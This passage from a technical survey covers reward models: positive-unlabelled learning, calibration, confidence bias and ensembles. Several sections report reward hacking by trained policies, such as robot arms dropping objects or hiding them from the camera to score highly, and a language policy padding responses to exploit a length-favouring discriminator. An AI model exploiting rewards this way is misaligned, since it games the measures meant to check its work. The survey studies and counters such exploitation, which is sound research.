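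q × L(good → 1) + max(−β, L(pool → 0) − q × L(good → 0))

The slack β, which is zero or a small positive number, allows for chance variation between small batches of training data. When the bracket falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which stops the network from rejecting the entire pool.

The floor also makes q a rough target for the share of the pool that the classifier accepts. When the loss counts mistakes, the bracket is non-negative only if A is at least qT. If T is 1 and the developer sets q to 0.5, the classifier has to accept at least half of the pool. If only a quarter of the pool is good, it accepts at least a third of the bad outputs. A perfect classifier would have A = 0.25 and a bracket of −0.25, so the algorithm would treat it as overfitted.

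### Two uses on simulated robots

Xu and Denil used this loss in two ways, each with a different meaning of "positive". In the first, the demonstrations are examples of success, the pool is the policy's stored experience, and D learns to classify success. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(s)), where s is the state the cameras show.

The second use starts from an ordinary reward model that has learned from states with known rewards, including states from failed attempts. The danger is that the policy finds unfamiliar states where the predicted reward is far too high. A separate discriminator therefore takes the states with known rewards as positives, and "positive" here means that the reward model can be trusted. The final reward is

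r̂(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

for a reward model r whose predictions are never negative. Here q is the share of the policy's states on which r is reliable. The filter can remove false positives that come from unfamiliar states, but a bad state that closely resembles the training data will pass.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The reward models took 64 × 64 pixel images as input. They learned from 50 trajectories for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and the researchers repeated each run five times.

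When the discriminator was the success classifier, every method came close to expert performance on walking. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the policy learned nothing. Adding image augmentation (random changes of colour, cropping and noise) made GAIL work, but the non-negative PU version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, augmented GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version did much better but did not reach optimal performance.

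In the second use, policies exploited the unfiltered reward model. The robot arm dropped the object and still collected a high reward because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. The non-negative PU filter gave no reward in such states, and policies trained with it on the lifting task performed about as well as policies trained with the true reward. A filter that treated all the policy's states as negative did worse, and its performance declined as it overfitted.

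Xu and Denil also tested the success classifier on held-out failed attempts, which few papers of this kind do. On the lifting task, the discriminators of both GAIL and the PU version classified almost none of these failures as successes, so measured F was near zero for both. The methods differed in T, because the PU version accepted 100% of held-out demonstrations throughout training, while GAIL accepted fewer and fewer. This result supports using PU learning to avoid rejecting good outputs, but it gives no evidence that PU learning lowers F. The set of failures was also fixed, whereas an improving policy may discover new kinds of failure.

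### Choosing q by trial

Xu and Denil acknowledge that q should rise during training, because successes make up a growing share of the stored experience as the policy improves. But they kept q constant and chose its value by searching over settings. For the success classifier, they chose 0.25 on walking, 0.5 on lifting and 0.7 on stacking. Stacking was the hardest task but had the highest q, so these values look more like tuning settings than estimates of how many attempts succeeded.

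On the lifting task, a low q made the discriminator classify all trajectories as failures, and a high q made it classify all of them as successes. At q = 0.5 it classified both held-out sets correctly. The researchers could see this because they had failed trajectories and the true returns of the policies, which a developer with only positive examples would not have. They say the method needs no "additional assumptions", but they used this extra information to choose q. Near the end of training, the share of policy states that the discriminator classified as successes was also close to q. This is weak evidence that q was right, because the loss itself pushes that share towards q.

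In a follow-up the next year, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) fixed q at 0.5 for every task instead of searching for it. They trained robot policies entirely from stored data on four manipulation tasks. Each task had 8,000 episodes, of which about a quarter were successful. The loss applies to single moments, not whole episodes, so a quarter is only a guide to the right q. They used 161 to 298 of the successful episodes as demonstrations and left the rest unlabelled. They used the plain PU loss without a floor. To limit overfitting, they used image augmentation and trained the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes.

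The method still produced good policies. On a block-sliding task, the average return was 214 with the PU loss, 173 without it, 312 with the true reward, and 58 when every demonstration was given a reward of 1 and all other data a reward of 0. On a banana-stacking task, the returns were 257, 232, 300 and 208, in the same order.

Another experiment in the paper indirectly tests how much a wrong q matters. Żołna and colleagues doubled the data for four simulated control tasks by adding only episodes from poor policies. This lowered the share of good data, but they kept q at 0.5. Returns rose by 10% on one task and 1% on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Policy training can therefore still work on some tasks with a poor value of q. One reason is that it requires only a useful ranking of the stored actions, whereas estimating F requires an accurate q. The experiment measured policy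 returns, not F.

These robot experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used small image networks in simulation, and the user had to supply the value of q. The problem of a discriminator penalising a policy for succeeding has since reappeared in work on language models.

### Demonstration rewards for reasoning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, assuming that this behaviour scores well. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) apply it to written solutions to medical, science and school mathematics questions. They warn that labelling all expert solutions good and all policy solutions bad teaches the discriminator to recognise style.

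Their remedy is to label each policy solution by its final answer, as positive if it matches the expert's and negative otherwise. Both sets now contain policy solutions, so the source of a solution no longer reveals its label. The negatives also include expert solutions with deliberate errors. An experiment with a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows the effect of each change. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, with correct solutions as the positives.

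| Labels for the discriminator | Policy's accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert good, policy bad | 31% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Matching answers good, others bad | 56% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus expert solutions with altered symbols | 56% | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Comparing answers improved the policy far more than any other change. The reward model in the last row is the best at ranking solutions, but its probabilities are the least accurate, so a solution at the 0.5 threshold does not necessarily have an even chance of being correct.

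Fanconi and colleagues' description of their method as needing no external verifier is true only in a narrow sense, because the method uses the expert's final answer as an answer key. Comparing answers finds many of the bad outputs that a purely positive data set lacks. This works for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, although it misses faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. An essay or a reply to a customer has no final answer to compare, so the developer has only the labels in the first row. The researchers also used correct answers on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep.

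On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 70.1% of questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, 85.8% with the learned reward, and 89.0% with a reward that checked solutions against the true answer. The learned reward reached 85.8% by scoring only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each solution. Scoring every token gave 38.4%. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven, but only if one picks the best of three scoring schemes for each.

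The failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, are informative about false positives. The learned reward could rise during training while accuracy on new questions did not improve, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding. This mismatch happened more often when the reward covered more of the tokens. The version that scored every token ended at 43.8% accuracy, below the 48.1% from fine-tuning.

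The discriminator's accuracy is also an unreliable warning sign. It should approach 50% when the policy matches the expert, but it also does so when the policy has learned to fool the discriminator. Fanconi and colleagues note that the drop means progress only if the policy's accuracy rises too, and checking that requires knowing the correct answers.

The gap between reward and accuracy in these runs is consistent with a growing number of false positives, but it does not establish F, because the average reward would also rise if correct solutions earned higher scores than before. The study measures AUROC and calibration error against true correctness, and neither gives F at a threshold. AUROC was also a poor predictor of training results. On GSM8K, it was 0.70 for the reward model that produced the 85.8% result and 0.71 for the one that produced the 38.4% result.

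### A reward that learned to like length

Open-ended answers have no reference answer to match, and Wiliński and colleagues (2026) keep the basic labels, treating expert responses as good and policy responses as bad. Their method, PARED, limits what the discriminator can learn by giving it only eight numbers per response. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the topic, and one is the length. The discriminator is a logistic model of these features, their squares and their products, so a developer can read its coefficients. The expert responses also come from a language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children.

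When the researchers trained the discriminator once and then kept it fixed, the policy learned to raise its reward by writing longer responses. Longer responses had initially looked more like the demonstrations, and the discriminator had learned positive coefficients for length. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The probability that the discriminator ranked a held-out expert response above a policy response fell to 0.076.

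Retraining the discriminator on recent policy responses stopped this. Responses stayed near 648 tokens, and the same probability was about 0.54. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the policy's responses with the original model's. After the initial fine-tuning, the policy won 79.0% of non-tied comparisons. Further training raised this to 85.8% with the retrained discriminator but lowered it to 58.1% with the fixed one. When the researchers removed length from the features, the two versions won 84.6% and 83.7%.

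Retraining removes a shortcut after the policy has begun to use it, but the new discriminator can detect only differences that its eight features capture. A fluent response with an invented fact may have the same topic, length and helpfulness score as a truthful one. The reward also fades as the policy approaches the demonstrations, which the ratio formula predicts and the paper states as a limitation.

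The discriminators also separated experts from a policy more easily than they separated a policy's better answers from its worse ones. In a test with a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, they ranked held-out expert responses above policy responses with probability 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when they chose the best of 16 responses from that model, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were often too similar for selection to help much. They measured policy quality as judged by another model, and had no set of known bad responses on which to measure F.

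### Scoring movement without negatives

A reward can also come from positive examples alone, without any pool. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, train a model on successful robot and human manipulation to predict how a scene should change over the next half second. The reward compares the actual change with this prediction. An image encoder turns each video frame into a long list of numbers, so a change between two frames is a vector. If u is the actual change and v is the predicted one, the core of the score is

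cos(u, v) × exp(−|log(‖u‖ / ‖v‖)|)

The cosine measures whether the change goes in the right direction, and the exponential measures whether it has the right size. A movement in exactly the right direction but half or twice as large as predicted scores 0.5. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. The full reward subtracts a further penalty for a wrong size. This can detect when a robot drops an object near the goal, where a reward based only on apparent progress may stay high.

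The approach doesn't require a value for q, but it assumes that deviations from the predicted change indicate failure. It may therefore give a low score to a correct movement that appears in no demonstration, or a high score to a mistake that barely changes the encoded image.

The researchers tested Dream2Reward on 400 real-robot trajectories with known outcomes, 234 successes and 166 failures. The probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for ROBOMETER and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine, two other robot reward models. Removing the language instruction lowered Dream2Reward's figure to 0.80, so the model does use the instruction.

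The make-up of the test set weakens this result. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A score that ranked human demonstrations above the policy's attempts, and ordered those attempts at random, would reach 0.93. Most of the 0.95 could therefore come from distinguishing the two sources, the same confusion that affects discriminators. A test on the 200 policy attempts alone, of which 34 succeeded, would be more informative.

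A simulation experiment gives better evidence that the reward is hard to exploit. The researchers trained policies to close a drawer and a microwave door using only the learned reward. Policies trained with Dream2Reward achieved nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. On the microwave task, the average reward late in training, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, differed from the true success rate by 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. This comparison covers only one task and does not measure F. A policy that nearly always succeeds also produces few failures on which to measure it.

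### Matching a judge's verdicts to verified ones

Researchers have also applied PU ideas to the evaluation of language models. Zhang and colleagues propose PUAudit, a method for auditing a language model that judges pairs of responses. It starts from verdicts that a human has confirmed, and the task is to decide which of the judge's unchecked verdicts are also right.

PUAudit represents each verdict as a direction. It turns the two responses into vectors using an existing encoder, by default one taken from a reward model. It then subtracts the loser's vector from the winner's and scales the difference to length 1. If the judge is right, the result should point towards better quality. Before matching, a filter removes confirmed verdicts that lie far from the others on the same type of question.

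PUAudit then uses optimal transport to match the confirmed verdicts with the unchecked ones. It gives the two groups equal total weight and moves weight from the confirmed group to the unchecked group over the smallest average distance, where the distance between two verdicts is 1 minus the cosine between their directions. Ordinary optimal transport would match every verdict, including the judge's mistakes, so PUAudit uses partial optimal transport, which moves only a share m of the weight and leaves the most distant verdicts unmatched. It keeps an unchecked verdict that receives at least half as much weight as the one that receives the most, and reverses it otherwise.

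Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough confirmed verdicts, all the matched weight falls on correct verdicts. The proof assumes a strong form of separability, in which all correct verdicts point in similar directions, within a cone around a common centre, and all wrong ones lie outside the cone by a clear margin. The filter can make the confirmed verdicts fit the cone, but it doesn't affect the unchecked ones. A correct verdict that rests on an unusual reason, such as preferring a blunt answer to a polished one, could lie outside the cone.

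The confirmed verdicts must also have the same distribution as the correct verdicts in the pool. This may not hold when humans review verdicts selectively, which is the setting the paper starts from.

Finally, m must not exceed the true share of correct verdicts, which corresponds to q. Suppose the judge is right on 700 of 1,000 unchecked verdicts and all the other assumptions hold. Each verdict can receive at most a thousandth of the weight, so PUAudit keeps about 1,000 × m verdicts and reverses the rest.

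| m | Correct verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts kept | Correct verdicts reversed | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The guarantee covers the first three rows, in which PUAudit keeps no wrong verdict. It does not cover correct verdicts that the method reverses, and with m = 0.4 the audit does no better than the judge. Choosing m well requires knowing q, but the positives and the pool determine only an upper limit for q. If a developer sets m to that limit, it may be too high for the guarantee to apply.

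Zhang and colleagues report that PUAudit agrees with human preferences more than the original judge does and is less biased by superficial features such as length. Agreement is a useful measure for an evaluation tool, but it combines false positives and false negatives. In the example, agreement is 90% at both m = 0.6 and m = 0.8, but PUAudit accepts none of the judge's 300 mistakes at m = 0.6 and a third of them at m = 0.8.

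## Why reward models trained on preferences are overconfident

Unlike demonstrations, preference data include a rejected response in every pair. A Bradley-Terry model trained on such pairs gives a probability for each verdict, but these probabilities are often too extreme, for three reasons. A developer therefore can't rely on low probabilities to catch the model's errors. Even when the probabilities are accurate, they describe which of two responses a person would prefer, whereas the false positive rate F depends on whether a single response is good.

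### One verdict per pair

Suppose 75% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and let g be A's score minus B's. The Bradley-Terry probability σ(g) equals 0.75 when g = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. If many annotators judge the pair, the average loss is

−0.75 log σ(g) − 0.25 log σ(−g)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score gap g is σ(g) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest at g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A larger gap raises the loss because a quarter of the verdicts favor the lower-scored response.

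Preference data often contain only one annotator's choice per pair. If that annotator chose A over B, the loss is −log σ(g), where g is A's reward minus B's. This loss is 0.29 at a gap of 1.10 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, even though a gap of 5 already implies that 99.3% of annotators prefer A. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this to a target probability of 1 for every pair, which the model can reach only with an infinite gap.

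Verdicts on similar pairs can keep the gap from growing too wide. A model that can't distinguish a thousand such pairs has to give them all about the same gap, and the verdicts for B keep that gap near 1.10. A large network can distinguish them, so it can fit a wide gap in whichever direction each annotator happened to choose, and it may then produce equally wide gaps on new pairs. At a gap of 5, the average loss on new verdicts is 1.26, compared with 0.56 at the correct gap. A model that always returns 0.5 has a lower loss, 0.69, even though the overconfident model ranks the responses correctly.

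Finer feedback addresses this cause directly. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses ratings of how much better the winner is to set a target probability below 1. With a target of 0.75, even if a pair has only one verdict, the loss is lowest when the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by 1.10.

### Measuring and shrinking the error

The expected calibration error (ECE), defined earlier, can also be computed on pairs. For each of 1,000 held-out pairs, we first record the probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher.

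| Stated probability | Pairs | Mean stated | Share ranked correctly | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

Each contribution is the difference multiplied by the bin's share of the pairs, and the contributions sum to 0.108. The model ranks 68.2% of pairs correctly but gives its rankings an average probability of 79%.

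As with single outputs, a model that always returns the same probability can have an ECE of zero. On pairs, a model that always returns 0.5 does so if every pair is counted in both orders, as in *RewardUQ*. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also warns that the ECE depends on the choice of bins, and treats it as secondary to measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The model that always returns 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0 for a perfect model.

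Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every gap g by the same positive number τ, called the temperature, so the probability becomes σ(g/τ). The developer chooses τ using labelled pairs held back from training, and a τ above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. In the table, a probability of 0.94 corresponds to a gap of 2.75 and the observed 0.78 to a gap of 1.27, so a τ of 2.17 corrects the top bin. It also lowers 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.52. If every pair has its bin's mean probability, the ECE falls from 0.108 to about 0.01.

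The model still ranks only 68.2% of pairs correctly, because dividing scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. It still ranks 110 of the 500 pairs in the top bin the wrong way round, but now assigns those rankings a probability of 0.78. If the developer also divides the threshold by τ, the same responses pass, so F and the true positive rate T don't change. If the developer leaves the threshold where it was, the effect is the same as choosing a different threshold for the original scores. Any other correction that preserves the order of the scores has the same limit, because a bad response that outscores a good one will continue to do so.

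*WildReward* (2026) made such a correction by fitting a scale and an offset for the score differences on half of the pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and measured an ECE below 3% on the other half. Among the pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half of the total, the model ranked 87% correctly. Rescaling cannot reverse the other 13%, which the model ranked wrongly by a clear margin.

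### Outputs unlike the training data

A reward model can also be overconfident because the outputs it scores differ from those it was trained on. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small reward model and a set of English summaries with human preferences. The researchers translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German.

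| Prompts | Responses | Pairs ranked correctly | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did far more harm than unfamiliar prompts. A second test used text with random words inserted, deleted or replaced. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When many changes made the responses nearly gibberish, confidence fell too. The model was then often wrong but also unsure, so it was better calibrated than on the original text.

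The mild changes are probably closer to those in policy training, where new outputs remain fluent and resemble the old ones. LeVine and colleagues caution that random word changes do not represent any real shift. Their model is also old and small by now. More recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as a language model writes it. Developers often read such a score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Process reward models usually learn from labelled steps, so the Bradley-Terry loss can't explain their overconfidence.

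*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured the true probability by stopping each solution at every step, having the same language model finish it eight times, and counting the correct answers. The table gives the ECE for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model, before and after the paper's correction. MATH-500 resembles the problems used to fit the correction, while AIME is a harder competition.

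| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors were mostly overestimates, partly because the process reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution. A weak model often fails from a partial solution that a strong one would complete correctly. A predictor that always returned zero would roughly match the 0.004 in the first row, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt.

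Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and two similar methods typically failed on AIME. One reason is that no temperature can bring a score of 0.9 below 0.5, even if the true chance of success is 0.1. They instead retrain parts of the network to predict quantiles of the success rate. The true rate should exceed the 10% quantile, for example, nine times out of ten. The retrained network can use the content of a problem, so it can lower the score of one solution without lowering them all.

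The overestimates matter when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, a true p of 0.1 requires 44 attempts, but a score of 0.9 suggests that two are enough. When Park and colleagues used the uncorrected scores in this way for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, the rule chose about one attempt per problem, and accuracy was 22.8%. With corrected scores it used 41 attempts on average and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always using 64.

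In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) evaluated the same process reward model on R1-Qwen-7B's AIME solutions and reported an uncorrected ECE of 0.77, compared with 0.51 in the earlier study. Since the model was the same, the two groups must have prepared the data or computed the error differently. Quantile regression was also less effective than in the earlier study, reducing the error only to 0.43, although this version trained just one layer on top of the network. Their own method, which learns a distribution of success rates for each partial solution, reached 0.42. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their correction depends on how well the original model ranks solutions and is sensitive to a shift in the problems.

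### A preference for confident wording

The third cause concerns the text of a response, which can state how confident the language model is. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of quality. The test used nearly 3,000 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. The researchers added an instruction to rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a line with a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

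The table shows three reward models, and the third appears twice, before and after a correction described below. Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a language model trained directly on preferences, and its probabilities serve as the reward.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Llama-3-8b-rm | Llama-3-8b-rm, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair: rejected response wins | 8% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| Chosen response against itself: high confidence wins | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
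| Rejected response against itself: high confidence wins | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Rejected with high confidence against chosen with low: rejected wins | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

The third row gives the clearest evidence of bias, because the two responses are identical apart from a random number. A good reward model would prefer the low number on a bad response, but ArmoRM preferred the high one in 87% of cases. In the last row, the numbers made ArmoRM favour the rejected response in most pairs, up from 8% originally. Any bad response that gains points this way is more likely to pass a threshold. The test compares scores without setting a threshold, so it does not measure F.

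Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for use with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training a policy on a reward. PPO-M changes the reward model. It continues training an existing model on the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where "high" and "low" refer to the appended confidence. The first term teaches the model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses, and the second to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. The corrected column shows the result. The model now favours low confidence on most rejected responses and ranks the original pairs about as well as before.

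PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during policy training. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining text as r̂, and computes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If m is 3, a response with r̂ = 1 ends up with −0.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and with 2.6 at a confidence of 0.1. A policy therefore loses reward by sounding sure of a below-average response.

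PPO-M gave the policy's stated confidence a lower ECE than ordinary PPO did in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did so in all 24. The comparisons covered two language models, six sets of questions and two prompting styles. When Llama-3-8B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.26 with ordinary PPO, 0.19 with PPO-M and 0.15 with PPO-C. But when it had to answer without reasoning, it got about 11% right and the ECE stayed above 0.80 with both corrections.

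The evidence that biased rewards cause the policy's overconfidence is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their results it lowered calibration error in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the model before PPO. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model's bias could affect training, the error rose in 15 of the 24.

A policy can also become overconfident without a biased reward model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones doesn't penalise guessing. It adds a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward, so that a confident wrong answer is penalised more than a hesitant one. Computing this score requires knowing which answers are wrong.

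Reward models overvalue several features of wording, including stated confidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of a response at a time and compared the reward models' preferences with people's. The mismatch exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, and was about 15% for structured formatting. Temperature scaling doesn't fix any of these errors, because the models rank the wrong response first and scaling doesn't change the ranking.

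### Why calibrated pairs leave F undetermined

PPO-C compares each score with an average over many prompts, which assumes that scores for different prompts share a scale. Preference training does not ensure this, because adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss. It also leaves the share of pairs ranked correctly and the ECE on pairs unchanged. More preference data doesn't help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

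For example, a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and the policy answers 1987 in one response and 1961 in another. Both are wrong (it fell in 1989), but 80% of annotators prefer 1987 because it is closer. A perfectly calibrated reward model scores the 1987 response about 1.4 higher than the other. The developer accepts any response that scores above 2.

| Constant added | Score of "1987" | Score of "1961" | Probability that "1987" wins | Accepted | F on this pair |
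|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2.6 | −4.0 | 0.80 | neither | 0 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | "1987" | 0.5 |
| +5 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.80 | both | 1 |

The preference data fit all three rows equally well. We also can't tell from them that both answers are wrong, because a correct answer could be preferred 80% of the time over another correct answer that is less clearly written. A rejected response may be good, as in the earlier example of two correct proofs, and the preferred response here is bad. So preference data, like demonstrations, contain no outputs that are known to be bad.

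*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, shows that the missing information matters. It used separate quality scores for the responses to compare pairs with equal margins, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Policies trained on the high-scoring pairs did better by 9.35 points overall.

In practice, one network scores every prompt, and its trained parameters determine the constant. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined how useful the resulting value is in six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings of single responses, using two data sets with human ratings of helpfulness, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half but 46–60% in HelpSteer2. The average human rating in HelpSteer2 hardly differs from prompt to prompt, yet differences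 between prompts account for 34–64% of the variance in the models' scores.

But the scores contain some information about which prompts have good responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score and again kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses, their mean helpfulness fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a 0–4 scale. Preference training doesn't guarantee that scores contain this information, and high accuracy on pairs doesn't show that they do. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. Of the larger models, the one without the term ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were 0.12 points less helpful.

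The same study also used ratings to set the threshold, based on the false discovery rate, here the share of accepted responses with a helpfulness rating below 2. For four of the six models, this rate changed by no more than five percentage points on new data. Setting the threshold this way requires rated responses, including poor ones.

If a reward model's probabilities concerned single outputs and were calibrated, a developer could estimate F without further labels. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for programming agents, uses this kind of calibration. An output with probability p of being good is bad with probability 1 − p, so in a large pool

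F = (sum of 1 − p over accepted outputs) / (sum of 1 − p over all outputs)

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 500 outputs, which it accepts, and 0.1 to another 500, which it rejects. The formula gives an expected 50 bad outputs among the accepted and 450 among the rejected, so the estimated F is 50/500 = 0.10. If the model is overconfident and only 70% of the accepted outputs are good, 150 of them are bad. With 450 bad outputs still among the rejected, the true F is 150/600 = 0.25.

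Checking for this error requires labelled bad outputs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measures calibration against absolute quality, using labels that sort the responses in RewardBench into bad, normal and good. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for an untuned language model acting as judge and 5.2% for the paper's best reward model.

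## Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

A developer can check a reward model's probabilities only on labelled outputs. Ensembles and Bayesian reward models are intended to identify unreliable scores without labels. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. The wider the spread of their scores for an output, the less the developer trusts the result. A Bayesian reward model provides a similar measure of spread from a single network. Both methods use the spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they work if bad outputs with high scores also have a large spread.

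### Combining several scores

Let r₁, …, r_K be the scores that K members give to one response. Their mean and standard deviation are

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k  and  s = √(Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1))

Suppose five ensemble members score an off-topic reply 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9. A policy trained against only the fifth would learn to write such replies. Averaging the scores lowers the reward to 2.8, and the standard deviation of 3.5 signals a problem.

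*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for turning the scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ. A common variant subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. For the off-topic reply, the minimum is 1 and the mean minus two standard deviations is −4.2.

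These rules are special cases of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show:

r̃ = −β log((1/K) Σ e^(−r_k / β))

The formula describes an adversary who shifts weight between members to lower the average score, subject to a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new weights and equal weights, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. As β grows, the penalty keeps the weights close to equal and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, r̃ is r̄ − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

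The variance penalty can be very inaccurate when scores are not normal. With β = 1, the exact formula gives the off-topic reply 1.4, while the variance version gives −3.3, even though no member scored it below 1. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. For normal scores, its relative error with K members is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues give a derivation but no experiments, so they explain what each rule assumes but not which performs best.

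All of these rules also assume that the members' scores share a zero point, which preference training doesn't provide. If one of two members always scores responses 5 higher than the other, they rank every response identically, but s is 3.5 everywhere and gives no information about reliability. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

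This makes the members comparable, but it sets the zero point by convention rather than by the quality of the answers. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators preferred 1987 to 1961 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. The added term would move the scores of these two wrong answers towards 0.7 and −0.7. Two correct answers with the same split of votes would get the same scores.

### What makes the members differ

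An ensemble needs some source of variety, because identical members always give the same scores. The simplest source is the random seed. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, members differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

Developers can also train each ensemble member on its own sample of pairs, drawn at random with replacement from the data. A sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the distinct pairs. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all the data, because a model trained on less data performs worse.

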